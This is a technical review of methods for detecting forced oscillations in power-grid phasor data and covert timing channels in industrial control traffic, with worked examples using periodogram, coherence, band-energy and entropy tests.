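Much of the recent work on grid oscillations builds on a detector proposed by Follum and Pierre (2016), in *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems*. It compares the periodogram of PMU data with a threshold at each frequency. To calculate the periodogram, the analyst takes N evenly spaced readings x[n], removes their mean and slow trend, and evaluates

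I(f) = (1/N) × |Σ x[n] e^(−2πifn/fₛ)|²

where fₛ is the sampling rate. This amounts to multiplying the record by a cosine and a sine of frequency f, adding up each set of products, squaring the two sums and dividing their total by N. A component at frequency f stays in step with the cosine and sine, so its products build up to a large sum. Products from other frequencies mostly cancel.

The cancellation varies erratically from one frequency to the next. If the noise is Gaussian with average level S(f), called the ambient spectrum, the probability that I(f) exceeds k times that level is e^(−k). So even when the record contains only noise, I(f) will exceed three times the ambient level at about 5 per cent of frequencies. A longer record adds more frequencies but does not reduce this scatter.

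The detector raises an alarm wherever I(f) is greater than k × S(f), and the analyst chooses k to give the desired false-alarm probability. S(f) has to be estimated from the data. The analyst can average the periodograms of many overlapping segments from a quiet period (Welch's method), or take the median of the periodogram at neighbouring frequencies, which a single narrow peak hardly changes.

The threshold follows S(f) because grid noise is much stronger at some frequencies than at others. A flat threshold would produce most of its false alarms near the natural modes and miss small oscillations elsewhere. For example, if it were set at 11.5 times the average noise level, it would be only 2.9 times the local level near a mode where the noise is four times the average, and each frequency there would cross it by chance in nearly 6 per cent of windows. In a quiet band with a tenth of the average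 noise, an oscillation would have to reach 115 times the local level to be detected.

Comparing each frequency with its own noise level also deals with a weakness of PMUs. Their filters shrink fast oscillations, but they shrink the ambient noise at the same frequency by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* and confirm it on synthetic waveforms, except at 10 Hz, where the simulated PMU's window cancelled the oscillation completely and the detector did no better than chance. Their model passes all the noise through the same filter as the oscillation. Noise that enters later, such as rounding in the reported values, would not shrink, so heavy attenuation could still reduce sensitivity in practice. Ou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Applicability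 and Limitation Analysis of PMU Data and Phasor Concept* that PMU data represent only low-frequency oscillations effectively. The two papers are compatible, because PMU data can give the wrong size for an oscillation and still be enough to detect it.

Follum and Pierre also run the test on several segments of data. A short segment can reveal a large oscillation quickly, but detecting a small oscillation takes a longer segment. They designed the scheme so that the highest detection probability among the segments keeps rising as the oscillation continues.

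### How long detection takes

White noise, which has the same level at every frequency, makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose a PMU reports 30 readings a second, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the analyst tests 1,000 frequencies. With this definition of the periodogram, the ambient level is σ² at every frequency. If the frequencies are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a window is

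1 − (1 − e^(−k))^1000

which is close to 1,000 × e^(−k) when it is small. For a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, k must be about 11.5.

A sinusoid of amplitude A adds A²N/4 to the periodogram at its own frequency. If A is one tenth of σ, the sinusoid has 1/200 of the noise variance and adds Nσ²/400. This reaches the threshold of 11.5σ² when N is about 4,600 readings, or 153 seconds. Noise can raise or lower the peak, so at that length the detector finds the sinusoid about 54 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent chance of detection requires about 7,200 readings, or four minutes.

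A year contains about 206,000 windows of 153 seconds, so a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent per window would produce about 2,000 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year requires raising k to about 19, and the sinusoid then takes just over four minutes to reach the threshold. False alarms fall 2,000-fold with a window less than twice as long because the false-alarm probability falls exponentially as k rises.

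These figures assume a search over 1,000 frequencies at which the periodogram gives independent values. They are spaced 1/153 Hz apart, so they cover 6.5 Hz of the 15 Hz available. The longer window has more closely spaced frequencies and needs about 1,660 of them to cover the same range, which raises the threshold for one false alarm a year from 18.7 to 19.1 times the noise level. The figures also assume that the sinusoid's frequency and amplitude stay constant throughout the window, and that its frequency is exactly one of those tested. If it lies halfway between two, its peak falls to 41 per cent of the calculated height.

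The calculation is most sensitive to the noise estimate. If the analyst estimates the ambient level 20 per cent too low, the effective threshold falls from 11.5 to 9.2, and the false-alarm probability rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10. The example covers one channel and windows that do not overlap. An operator who tests 300 PMUs separately would get about 300 false alarms a year instead of one, and k would have to rise by another 5.7 to bring the number back to one.

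Published tests often use looser settings. Mishra and colleagues allow a false-alarm probability of 10 per cent for each one-minute window. On live data, this would produce more than 50,000 false alarms a year at each frequency tested, so a control room could not use that setting. Their simulations still support the comparison between detectors.

### What the refinements add

Combining channels saves the most time. Suppose four PMUs record the same small sinusoid with independent noise, and the analyst divides each periodogram by its own ambient level and adds the results. For a 1 per cent false-alarm probability, the sum must reach 18.7, much less than four times the single-channel threshold of 11.5. The sinusoid reaches this level after 62 seconds, compared with 153 seconds for one channel.

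Real PMUs share some of their noise because they are on the same grid. If their noise were identical, adding them would gain nothing. *A Multi-Channel Method for Detecting Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* (2016) therefore sets the detection threshold from the correlation between channels. The combined test outperformed the single-channel version on simulated and measured data. Follum (2015), in *Detection of Forced Oscillations in Power Systems with Multichannel Methods*, also found that using several channels shortens the delay before detection.

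Many oscillations are not pure sinusoids, so they also have power at multiples of their basic frequency, called harmonics. *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Incorporating Harmonic Information* (2019) reports that using harmonics significantly improves detection at a given false-alarm probability. How much they help depends on the waveform. For short, sharp pulses with four equally strong harmonics, adding their power with equal weight quadruples the signal but raises the detection threshold only from 11.5 to 18.7. For a square wave, the next harmonic has a ninth of the power of the first. Adding it with equal weight raises the threshold by 24 per cent but the signal by only 11 per cent, so testing the basic frequency alone works better.

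*Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Using Multitaper Approach* (Khan and Pierre, 2019) presents a method that needs no separate estimate of the ambient spectrum. It multiplies the same record by several weighting curves, called tapers, and obtains a nearly independent estimate from each. A steady oscillation contributes consistently to all the estimates, while noise does not. The test compares the consistent part with the remainder, so the noise level comes from the same minutes as the signal. This is useful on a grid whose noise changes through the day, and Khan and Pierre report that results on field data suggest the method is usable. However, the test would count part of a coded signal as noise, which would raise the threshold for detecting it. The same can happen when the plain detector takes its noise level from neighbouring frequencies.

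Self-coherence measures how strongly a record correlates with a delayed copy of itself at each frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sustained oscillation stays correlated after the delay, while noise loses its correlation if the delay is long enough. *A Survey on Forced Oscillations in Power System* (Ghorbaniparvar, 2016) describes a simulation in which a six-second delay was enough for an 8 Hz oscillation to cross a 1 per cent threshold within 40 seconds of data. Slow modes need a longer delay, because a swing at 0.3 Hz with 10 per cent damping still has about a third of its initial amplitude after six seconds.

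The best field test of self-coherence used 227 days of data from 31 PMUs in the western United States. In *Integration of a Self-Coherence Algorithm into DISAT for Forced Oscillation Detection*, Follum, Amidan and Tuffner (2015) flagged 117 minutes as unusual, about one in 2,800. They checked the flagged minutes with periodograms and found clear evidence of an oscillation in 110. This check does not measure how many oscillations the algorithm missed.

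Four of the other seven minutes are more interesting for a search for messages, because their self-coherence was above 0.82 but the periodogram showed no clear peak. Follum and colleagues suggest that a random disturbance had spread its energy over several hertz, a case in which they consider coherence the better test. A simpler explanation may be numerical error, which had produced false peaks above 20 Hz and led the researchers to exclude those frequencies. Most of the coherence peaks in these four minutes lay between 16 and 20 Hz, where the same errors could have occurred.

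A later version of the software offers both the periodogram and self-coherence tests on several channels. *Forced Oscillation Detection and Analysis with the DISAT Application* (Follum and Tuffner, 2016) reports that the periodogram can detect very small oscillations but needs several minutes of data, which makes their start and end times less precise. Self-coherence misses the smallest oscillations but gives more precise times for the others. In one minute of data, two groups of missing readings got past the data filter and caused a false detection. *Statistical Performance of Forced Oscillation Detectors in the Presence of Missing Measurements* (Follum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) identifies a way to extend a detector's performance when large segments of data are missing.

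Start and end times matter when an analyst suspects an on-off code. In one hour of data, Follum and Tuffner's software listed five separate occurrences of an oscillation. A plot of the periodogram test, including values below the threshold, showed that the oscillation had never stopped completely but had weakened enough between detections to drop below the threshold. An analyst working only from the list of alarms could have mistaken the five detections for an on-off pattern.

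Changepoint detection uses the measurements to estimate when an oscillation starts and stops. In *Rapid and Accurate Changepoint Detection of Power System Forced Oscillations*, Dosiek, Karn and Liu (2026) first estimate the oscillation's frequency, amplitude and phase from the whole record, then multiply the record by a sinusoid with those values. The product averages half the square of the oscillation's amplitude while the oscillation is present and zero while it is absent. An algorithm then divides the product into segments with different averages, and a penalty for each extra division prevents it from adding divisions to fit noise.

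The method was tested on simulated 25-minute records containing a ten-minute oscillation at 0.370 Hz, very close to a natural mode at 0.372 Hz. The new version took 8 milliseconds on average, compared with 363 for the previous one, and was about as accurate. Tests on real PMU data are still to come. In these trials the method was set to ignore anything shorter than 12 seconds, and it assumes a single phase for the whole record. An analyst looking for a code would have to change both the setting and the assumption.

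### Separating forced from natural oscillations

Once a peak has crossed the threshold, the analyst needs to know whether something is driving it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2017) stresses that the answer affects which methods are appropriate and how to interpret their results. A plot against time is little help, because a weakly damped system, a limit cycle and a forced oscillation can look similar, as they do in the examples in *Data-Driven Diagnostics of Mechanism and Source of Sustained Oscillations* (2015).

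The width of a spectral peak helps distinguish a forced oscillation from a natural mode. When random loads excite a natural mode, the peak's width is about twice the mode's damping ratio times its frequency, or 0.08 Hz for a 0.4 Hz mode with 10 per cent damping. That width stays the same however long the record is, but the peak of a forced oscillation with a stable clock keeps getting narrower and taller as the record grows. In Ghorbaniparvar's simulated data, the spectrum of a 30-second record had four peaks, three of them from natural modes. With a 24-hour record, only the forced oscillation at 5 Hz stood out.

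The width of a spectral peak does not always show whether it comes from a natural mode or a forced oscillation. A natural mode at 0.4 Hz with 0.5 per cent damping has a peak 0.004 Hz wide, which is too narrow to distinguish from a forced oscillation in a four-minute record. A forced oscillation whose timing drifts, such as the load of an AI training run, can have a peak as wide as a natural mode's.

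A different method compares an oscillation's power at two sites. Each natural mode makes some places swing more than others, in its own pattern, even when only random loads excite it. If an oscillation is natural, the ratio of its power at the two sites should be about the same as the ratio in ordinary noise at that frequency. If it is driven at a frequency away from any mode, the ratio depends on where its source is.

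Ghorbaniparvar tested the idea on a small simulated grid with modes at 0.53, 1.14 and 1.18 Hz. The method correctly identified a forced oscillation at 2 Hz, where the power ratio was 2,123 during the oscillation and 3.2 without it. With the same source at 1.14 Hz, the ratios were 105 and 133, and at 0.53 Hz they were 0.19 and 0.36, so the method wrongly classed both oscillations as natural. Near a mode, the grid amplifies the mode's own pattern, which hides the pattern of the source. The method also classed a natural oscillation correctly, but that result is questionable. Ghorbaniparvar calls its two ratios, 0.0017 and 0.2544, very close, although one is about 150 times the other.

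Tang and Wang (2019), in *A Periodogram-Based Method to Identify Forced and Natural Oscillations Using PMUs*, use the whole shape of the spectrum to try to tell forced from natural oscillations near a mode. In their model of a forced oscillation, noise is added to a perfectly regular motion. In a limit cycle, which they count as natural, noise disturbs the timing of the motion itself, which gradually drifts out of step. They fit both models to the periodogram, choose the better fit, and calculate a score between 0 and 1. The score was 1 for a forced oscillation at 0.15 Hz, near a mode at 0.12 Hz, and practically 0 for a limit cycle.

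Those two cases came from one simulated network, and the method assumes that other explanations, such as a weakly damped mode, have already been ruled out. The two frequencies were also not very close, since their 0.03 Hz difference is 15 times the smallest that the spectrum can resolve with the 500 seconds of data Tang and Wang used. The Nevada generator described earlier oscillated at a frequency only 0.008 Hz from a mode. When the frequencies are that close, the analyst needs evidence of where the energy enters the grid, which energy-flow methods can provide. A sender's oscillation is always forced, so wrongly classifying it as natural could end an investigation before anyone looks for a source.

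### Why a message may have no clear peak

A signal has to change to carry information, and each change takes energy away from its main frequency. Suppose the sinusoid in the worked example carries a message by either keeping or reversing its phase every ten seconds. A 153-second window contains about 15 of these intervals, called symbols. Their contributions to the periodogram sum would all have the same sign if the sinusoid were steady, but the message makes some positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. On average, the peak is about a fifteenth as high, or 0.75 times the noise level instead of 11.5.

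The missing energy has moved to nearby frequencies, mostly within 0.1 Hz on either side. A longer record contains more symbols, but their signs are just as mixed, so the average height stays at 0.75 times the noise level, and a test for a single line would usually miss this message. The peak is about 0.09 Hz wide at half its height, almost the same as a natural mode at 0.4 Hz with 10 per cent damping, so someone who did notice it could mistake it for a mode.

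Simpler codes are easier to find. If the sender switches an oscillation on and off, a steady line remains with, on average, half the original amplitude and a quarter of the original peak height. A message that repeats exactly also produces lines, spaced at the repetition rate. The line test is therefore worth running, although a negative result doesn't rule out a message.

Some codes use no oscillation. The power station in the opening example used one-minute symbols, which put most of their energy below 0.017 Hz. Follum, Amidan and Tuffner removed variation below 0.1 Hz before running their test because it interferes with detecting oscillations, and Mishra and colleagues likewise treat it as slow trend. A detector set up this way removes the slow code before the test, so the analyst has to search the low frequencies separately, without that filter and with a baseline for ordinary drift.

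### Tests for a coded signal

Some tests do not need a single sharp peak in the spectrum. The evidence for them on grid data comes from researchers who were looking for faults, so none of it involved a message.

| Test | What the analyst compares | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Band energy | Power in a whole band with its normal level | Grid monitoring; tried on field data |
| Coherence between sites | Variation at one site with variation at another | Grid monitoring |
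| Symbol-rate test | The record with a delayed copy, looking for regular timing | Radio engineering; use on grid data would be a transfer |

Band energy is the sum of the periodogram over a range of frequencies, so it captures the energy of a message spread across that range. Grid operators already use it. Older systems relied on thresholds set by hand, but *Statistics-Based Thresholds for RMS-Energy Oscillation Detectors* (Follum, Holzer and Etingov, 2021) derives a threshold from the false-alarm probability. On field data, a detector using this threshold consistently detected disturbances, with few false alarms.

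The choice of band strongly affects detection. The message in the example occupies a band 0.2 Hz wide, which contains about 31 of the tested frequencies in a 153-second window. Over that band, the message raises the total by 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise. Over the commonly used band from 1 to 5 Hz, it would raise the total by only about half a standard deviation. Even with the 0.2 Hz band, it takes 18 minutes of data for the message to raise the total by five standard deviations.

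Simulations show the same effect for ordinary oscillations. Mishra and colleagues added an 8 Hz oscillation with an amplitude of 1 per cent to a voltage. The periodogram detected it almost every time, but an energy detector covering 1 to 15 Hz detected it in fewer than 20 per cent of trials. *Optimally Setting RMS Energy Bands for Detecting Oscillations* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the bands from the ambient spectrum. In a simulated grid with one mode at 0.5 Hz, moving a band boundary from 1.85 to 1.35 Hz more than doubled the detection of some oscillations at 1.6 Hz, because their band no longer included the noisy region near the mode. The change made little difference for the smallest oscillations.

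A rise in band energy is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence by itself. The message in the example raises the power in its band by about a third, and a grid's natural variation over a day or a season can easily be that large. Averaging for longer does not remove an error in the baseline.

Coherence between two sites depends less on the noise level. The calculation is the same as for self-coherence, but with a second site in place of the delayed copy, so it can detect an irregular message if both sites record it. If a message adds a third to the noise at each site, and the noise at the two sites is unrelated, the coherence is (1/4)², or about 0.06. For L independent segments of data, unrelated noise exceeds a coherence c with probability (1 − c)^(L−1). A coherence of 0.06 is therefore significant at the 1 per cent level after a little over 70 segments, or about 12 minutes of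 data if each segment lasts ten seconds.

Noise at different sites on a grid is never completely unrelated. Two frequency meters on the same network record nearly the same slow variation, and every natural mode of oscillation links distant sites. These links can produce false peaks, which Ghorbaniparvar lists as a drawback of the method. It makes more sense to compare the power output of two plants after subtracting their expected droop response, and to judge the result against their usual coherence. A high value still does not show where a signal came from, since a third plant could have moved both.

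The remaining test detects the regular timing of the symbols. In the power station example, the output is set each minute to either high, counted as +1, or low, counted as −1. Suppose each reading is multiplied by the one from 30 seconds earlier. In the second half of every minute, both readings belong to the same symbol, so the product is always +1. In the first half, they belong to different symbols, so the product is +1 or −1 at random. Averaged over many minutes, the product is 0 in the first half of each minute and 1 in the second. This pattern repeats every minute even though the message never does, so the product's spectrum has a peak at the symbol rate.

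Radio engineers call a signal of this kind cyclostationary, which *Sub-Nyquist Cyclostationary Detection for Cognitive Radio* (2016) defines as having an average and a correlation with delayed copies of itself that vary periodically. *Analog to Digital Cognitive Radio* (2017) explains that the peaks lie at frequencies set mainly by the carrier and the symbol rate. Noise with constant statistics has no such peaks, however strong it is. The test can therefore find weak radio signals when the noise level is uncertain and measuring band energy works poorly.

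The advantage may be smaller on a grid. *Multi-cycle Cyclostationary based Spectrum Sensing Algorithm for OFDM Signals with Noise Uncertainty* (2013) assumes that the noise statistics never change, but much benign variation on a grid is periodic. Power plants change output on the hour, training runs repeat their steps, and a data centre that adjusts its power every two seconds to support the grid would produce a peak at 0.5 Hz. The test also multiplies noise by noise, so detecting a weak signal requires a long record. The analyst usually does not know the symbol rate, and trying more rates and delays raises the threshold, just as trying more frequencies does in the periodogram test.

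## Finding information in the timing of events

A controller can send a message through the timing of its actions without changing their size. This is called a timing channel. For example, the controller could adjust a transformer a minute early to mean one thing and a minute late to mean another. The voltage would still end up where it should be, and the power spectrum would hardly change. To look for a timing channel, an analyst needs a list of event times and tests that work on the intervals between them.

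### Event times in the plant and on the network

Some event times come from the physical process, such as when a control centre gives a generator a new set-point, a circuit breaker opens or closes, or a tap changer moves a transformer's ratio by a step to correct the voltage. A valve stroke has a start and an end, so its duration can vary as well as its timing. Other event times come from the data network, where each telemetry message arrives at the control centre at a particular time.

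An event and the message that reports it can have quite different timing. If SCADA polls a breaker every four seconds, the message arrives on schedule no matter when the breaker opened between polls. The arrival time contains almost no information about the breaker, and the reading shows only that it opened sometime in those four seconds. Malware in a network device could also delay messages while every breaker and valve operates normally.

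Lamshöft describes a scenario from Herzberg and Kfir in which a controller at a water-treatment tank opens a valve to raise the pH. The valve's corrupt actuator signals a second controller by moving quickly or slowly, and the second controller can tell which from its own pH sensor. Every command leaves on time with the correct content, so the network traffic does not reveal the signal. To find it, an analyst would have to compare the valve's stroke times with its earlier ones.

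Researchers designed most published tests for computer networks, where a single connection can produce thousands of packets in a few minutes. The tests need only a list of intervals, so they also work on physical events, but plants produce far fewer events. Time stamps can also hold information directly. *SCAMPER* (Krishnamurthy, Karri and Khorrami, 2025) shows that spare precision in PMU time stamps can hold either hidden data or a check that nobody has altered the measurements.

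### Comparing intervals with a baseline

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of intervals, one from the suspect record and one from a baseline. For every length x, the analyst works out what fraction of each set is no longer than x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions:

KS = max |S₁(x) − S₂(x)|

If 30 per cent of normal intervals and 70 per cent of suspect ones are shorter than five minutes, the statistic is at least 0.4. The test does not assume any particular distribution, which is useful because plant events rarely follow a standard one. However, it ignores the order of the intervals and can miss many small differences if none produces a large gap.

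Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, looked for regularity instead. They built a simple channel that either sent a packet or stayed silent in each fixed time slot, and compared it with ordinary traffic in samples of 2,000 packets. Their regularity test divides the intervals into windows of, say, 100 and calculates the standard deviation σ of each window. It then compares every pair of windows:

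regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ, for all i < j

Ordinary traffic comes in bursts and lulls, so σ changes from window to window and the score is high. A channel that keeps using the same code has nearly the same σ throughout, so its score is low. With windows of 100, the covert traffic had an average score of 4.6, while ordinary traffic averaged between 16 and 62, depending on the application and the data set. Some ordinary traffic, including one file transfer, scored as low as the channel because a computer sending data at full speed also produces even intervals.

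Their other test, ε-similarity, sorts the intervals by length and measures the relative difference between each interval and the next. The score is the percentage of differences smaller than a chosen value ε. When packets occupy fixed slots, the intervals cluster at multiples of the slot length, so most neighbours in the sorted list are nearly equal. With ε at 0.005, the covert traffic scored 40 per cent, while ordinary web, Telnet and file-transfer traffic scored between 8 and 11 per cent.

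Cabuk and colleagues combined the scores for seven values of ε by majority vote. This detected every sample of the simple channel, but at most settings it also falsely flagged 10 per cent of the ordinary traffic. They had only ten ordinary samples of each type, so 10 per cent means one sample. When they replaced half of the covert traffic with ordinary traffic, the test missed at least about 87 per cent of the samples at every setting. The regularity test detected the simple channel without any false alarms, but it failed once the channel varied its slot length or included ordinary traffic.

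### Entropy and the order of intervals

Entropy measures how evenly a set of values spreads over a number of bins. If a fraction p of the intervals falls in each bin, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when the intervals fill five bins equally, and zero when they all fall in the same bin. In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) set the bin edges so that normal traffic fills the bins equally. Traffic with a different distribution fills some bins more than others, which lowers the entropy. Gianvecchio and Wang used 65,536 bins for this test so that small changes throughout the distribution would add up.

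Entropy calculated this way still ignores order. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next interval is when the previous ones are known. To calculate it, the analyst counts patterns of m successive bin numbers and subtracts the entropy of the patterns of length m − 1 from the entropy of the patterns of length m. Long patterns cause a problem because most of them occur only once in a small sample. Each then seems to predict its next interval perfectly, and the conditional entropy falls towards zero even for random data. The corrected version adds a penalty:

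CCE(m) = CE(m) + (fraction of patterns of length m that occur only once) × H

CE(m) is the uncorrected conditional entropy and H is the entropy of single intervals. As m increases, CE falls and the penalty rises. The score is the lowest total of the two. Gianvecchio and Wang used only five bins for this test, few enough that patterns still repeat and can be counted.

A low score means that the intervals follow a repetitive sequence. A high score can also be suspicious, because each interval in ordinary web traffic depends partly on the ones before it. In a covert channel, the next interval depends instead on the next part of the message, so the score rises towards 2.32 bits.

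Gianvecchio and Wang ran four tests 100 times each on samples of 2,000 packets, and set the cutoffs so that 1 per cent of ordinary samples would give false alarms. They used three channels: the slot channel of Cabuk and colleagues, one that reused real intervals in a new order, and one that added delays of up to 20 milliseconds to existing traffic.

| Test | Slot channel | Real intervals in a new order | Small added delays |
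|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The reordered intervals had the same distribution as real traffic, so only the test that considers order detected them. Only the test with thousands of narrow bins detected the added delays, which raised the average interval from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds and left the order mostly intact. An analyst therefore needs both entropy tests, and a sender who could imitate both the distribution and the order might still escape them.

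The cutoffs are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers had 100 ordinary samples of each kind, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate depends on the one or two most extreme samples. Some of the published entropy scores also contradict the definition. The entropy of 2,000 intervals can't exceed 11 bits, but ordinary web traffic averaged 17.8, so the software probably included a correction that the formula leaves out. For the channel with added delays, scores below 21.2 count as covert, but the ordinary traffic averaged 19.4, so that cutoff would flag far more than 1 per cent of ordinary samples. The covert traffic averaged 9.4, so the test seems to separate the two, but an operator would have to set new cutoffs from its own data.

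### Newer detectors and industrial traffic

Detection still relies largely on these ideas. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest* (2026) groups the established methods into tests of shape, regularity and entropy, and describes machine-learning methods that mostly use the same intervals between packets. One group of researchers used traffic from seven timing channels to test methods that flag samples far from their neighbours. These methods could detect anomalies but not identify which technique had produced them.

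On industrial networks, machine learning has been more successful with the content of messages. Omar (2026), in *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks*, tested detectors on 11.4 million packets of Modbus, a common protocol for communicating with industrial controllers. A detector that used only the network headers separated attacks from normal traffic with 51.8 per cent accuracy, because SCADA messages have very similar headers. Adding eight bytes of the Modbus message raised accuracy to 98.1 per cent.

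These were known attacks rather than hidden messages, but one of the failures also applies to timing channels. In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and resends it later. Omar points out that methods that examine packets one at a time can't detect this. They can't detect a timing channel either, because its information is in the intervals between packets.

Li and Chasaki (2022), in *Network-Based Machine Learning Detection of Covert Channel Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, group packets into flows and calculate the entropy of their contents. They report detection performance above 99 per cent, even against channels that use advanced evasion. Their system needs no model of the physical process, which makes it easier to install, but it could not detect the slow valve at the water tank. In a 2019 paper cited by *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic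 via Search-Based Optimization* (2026), Lin and Nadjm-Tehrani did study timing patterns in spontaneous SCADA traffic, although they were looking for anomalies in general.

Lamshöft's dissertation shows that detection depends heavily on the channel. Simple scripts found data hidden in two parts of Modbus messages every time, with no false alarms. Data hidden in the last digits of sensor readings was harder to find. Tom Neubert trained two classifiers on readings from an experimental water-treatment plant. They detected more than 80 per cent of the altered readings when nearly all readings carried hidden data, but only 41 to 42 per cent when one in three did. These experiments did not involve event times, but a sender who alters only some events would probably also be harder to detect.

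Lamshöft doubts that current machine-learning detectors are ready for working plants. Most learn from examples of one particular channel, and an operator is unlikely to have such examples. Many recent detectors also raise too many false alarms. The weakness of common intrusion-detection systems is that most check packets individually. An advantage of timing tests over content tests is that many still work on encrypted traffic.

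### A worked example with set-point changes

Suppose a controller normally changes a generator's set-point at random, once every ten minutes on average. An analyst sorts the intervals between changes into five bins, with edges at 2.2, 5.1, 9.2 and 16.1 minutes so that normal intervals fill the bins equally. After a software update, the analyst records 40 intervals over six hours, most of them close to either 6 or 12 minutes.

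| Interval | Expected from baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2.2 minutes | 8 | 1 |
| 2.2 to 5.1 minutes | 8 | 2 |
| 5.1 to 9.2 minutes | 8 | 18 |
| 9.2 to 16.1 minutes | 8 | 17 |
| Over 16.1 minutes | 8 | 2 |

The fractions are 0.025, 0.05, 0.45, 0.425 and 0.05, and their entropy is 1.61 bits, compared with a maximum of 2.32. Even normal intervals would rarely fill the bins exactly equally, so the analyst needs to know how low the entropy could fall by chance. For N independent intervals, the quantity

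G = 2 × N × ln 2 × (2.32 − H)

exceeds 13.3 in about 1 per cent of normal samples. With 40 intervals, this puts the cutoff at 2.08 bits. The observed value of G is about 40, which chance would produce roughly once in 20 million samples. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test agrees: its statistic is about 0.37, and the 1 per cent cutoff for 40 intervals is about 0.26.

About 20 intervals would be enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a pattern this strong. But the formula for G is unreliable with fewer than about five expected intervals in each bin, so 25 is a safer minimum. If only a quarter of the intervals followed the two-value pattern and the rest were normal, the entropy would be 2.28 bits, and the analyst would need about 360 intervals, or two and a half days of data.

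The order of the intervals can help indicate what produced them. If the two values strictly alternate, each interval determines the next and the conditional entropy is zero. A faulty control loop that takes 6 minutes to drift up and 12 to drift down could produce this pattern. If the two values follow each other like coin tosses, the conditional entropy is one bit per interval. This is consistent with a coded message, but also with any random choice between two delays.

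The corrected conditional entropy test would be a poor first test here. Gianvecchio and Wang note that it applies to complex processes such as network traffic, but not to simple ones whose values are independent. This controller's normal intervals are independent, so a message encoded by reordering them would not change the score.

The intervals could also have an innocent cause. A dispatch centre that sends instructions every 6 minutes and sometimes leaves one out would produce intervals that are multiples of 6 minutes. Random omissions would also produce gaps of 18 minutes or more, but the record has only two intervals longer than 16.1 minutes. Something would therefore have to keep the centre from leaving out two instructions in a row, and its staff could say whether anything does.

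### How the tests go wrong on plant data

The first difficulty is collecting enough events. Network researchers could take 2,000 packets for each sample. A controller that acts every ten minutes takes two weeks to produce 2,000 intervals, and a tap changer that moves ten times a day takes more than six months. Lamshöft describes a building that closes its windows at the same time every evening, where a shift of one minute could carry information. Even the 25 intervals in the worked example would take nearly a month to collect from that building.

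Having few events also limits the choice of test. The regularity test can't compare windows of 100 intervals if the whole record contains 40. The entropy test with 65,536 bins needs at least that many normal intervals to set the edges, which would take 15 months to collect at one event every ten minutes. Gianvecchio and Wang used 10 million packets. Coarser bins need less data but would miss small delays like those in their third channel.

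Industrial equipment also creates regularity. *Short-Window Micro-Behavioral Triage for High-Throughput Firewall Telemetry* identifies malware that contacts its operator at fixed times by the low variation in the intervals between contacts. That test is reasonable for office computers, but normal SCADA polling has the same low variation. Controllers also run their programs in cycles, and Lamshöft describes the cycle times as generally static with only minor fluctuations. A controller can act only at certain points in its cycle, so the intervals between its actions tend to be multiples of the cycle time.

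Polling has a much larger effect. Suppose an archive records 2,000 events by polling every four seconds, and no interval between events is longer than five minutes. The recorded intervals can take only 75 different values, so at least 96 per cent of neighbouring intervals in the sorted list are identical. This makes the ε-similarity score more than twice that of Cabuk and colleagues' covert channel. The analyst should compare the record with a baseline from the same instruments and use bins several polling periods wide.

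A deadband can create two clusters of intervals even when the timing carries no message. Suppose a meter reports each time a generator's output has moved by 1 megawatt. If the output rises by 2 megawatts a minute and falls by 1 megawatt a minute, reports arrive every 30 seconds on the way up and every 60 seconds on the way down. The intervals cluster at two values, as they did in the worked example, although the generator is only following its load. The analyst can check for this by comparing the report times with the generator's output.

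A constant clock error disappears when the analyst subtracts two time stamps from the same device, but a correction made between them does not. If a clock gains 20 milliseconds an hour and the software resets it every hour, one interval each hour appears about 20 milliseconds too short. This error is as large as the longest delay in Gianvecchio and Wang's third channel, and it recurs on a fixed schedule.

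Ordinary maintenance can trigger an alarm sooner than a message does. In the worked example, suppose engineers retune the controller so that it acts every seven minutes on average instead of every ten, still at random. This changes the distribution of intervals, so the five-bin entropy test would have a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm after about 210 intervals, or one day. With the weaker message, which codes a quarter of the intervals, the test would take two and a half days to reach the same chance.

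*Real-Time Covert Timing Channel Detection in Networked Virtual Environments* argues that methods based on historical traffic do not suit highly dynamic, noisy settings such as cloud computing. It offers a test based on wavelets, which separate a record into slow and fast changes. A plant also has similar machines to compare. If two generators have the same duty and only one changes its timing, a general change in load probably did not cause it.

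Lamshöft also recommends comparing events and data from different places to find contradictions, such as a water level that rises while the valve is supposedly closed, which doesn't require a baseline of past intervals. For a suspected timing channel in a valve, the analyst can compare the time of the command with when the valve reached its end position and when the flow changed. If the command was on time but the flow was repeatedly late, the cause lies between the controller and the pipe, and an engineer can inspect the valve for friction or altered software.

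## Tracing an oscillation to its source with phasor measurements

A spectral or timing test can detect unusual variation, but the analyst still has to find the machine causing it. On a power grid, looking for the largest swing often leads to the wrong plant.

### Why the largest swing can be far from the source

If equipment drives an oscillation close to the frequency of a natural mode, each push adds to the swing already under way. Engineers call this resonance. For a single mode, the response grows by a factor of

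1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

compared with a very slow disturbance of the same size. Here r is the driving frequency divided by the mode's frequency, and ζ is the damping ratio. With 10 per cent damping, the factor is 5 when the two frequencies match, 2.5 when the driving frequency is 20 per cent lower, and 1.3 when it is half the mode's frequency. With 3 per cent damping, an exact match gives a factor of nearly 17.

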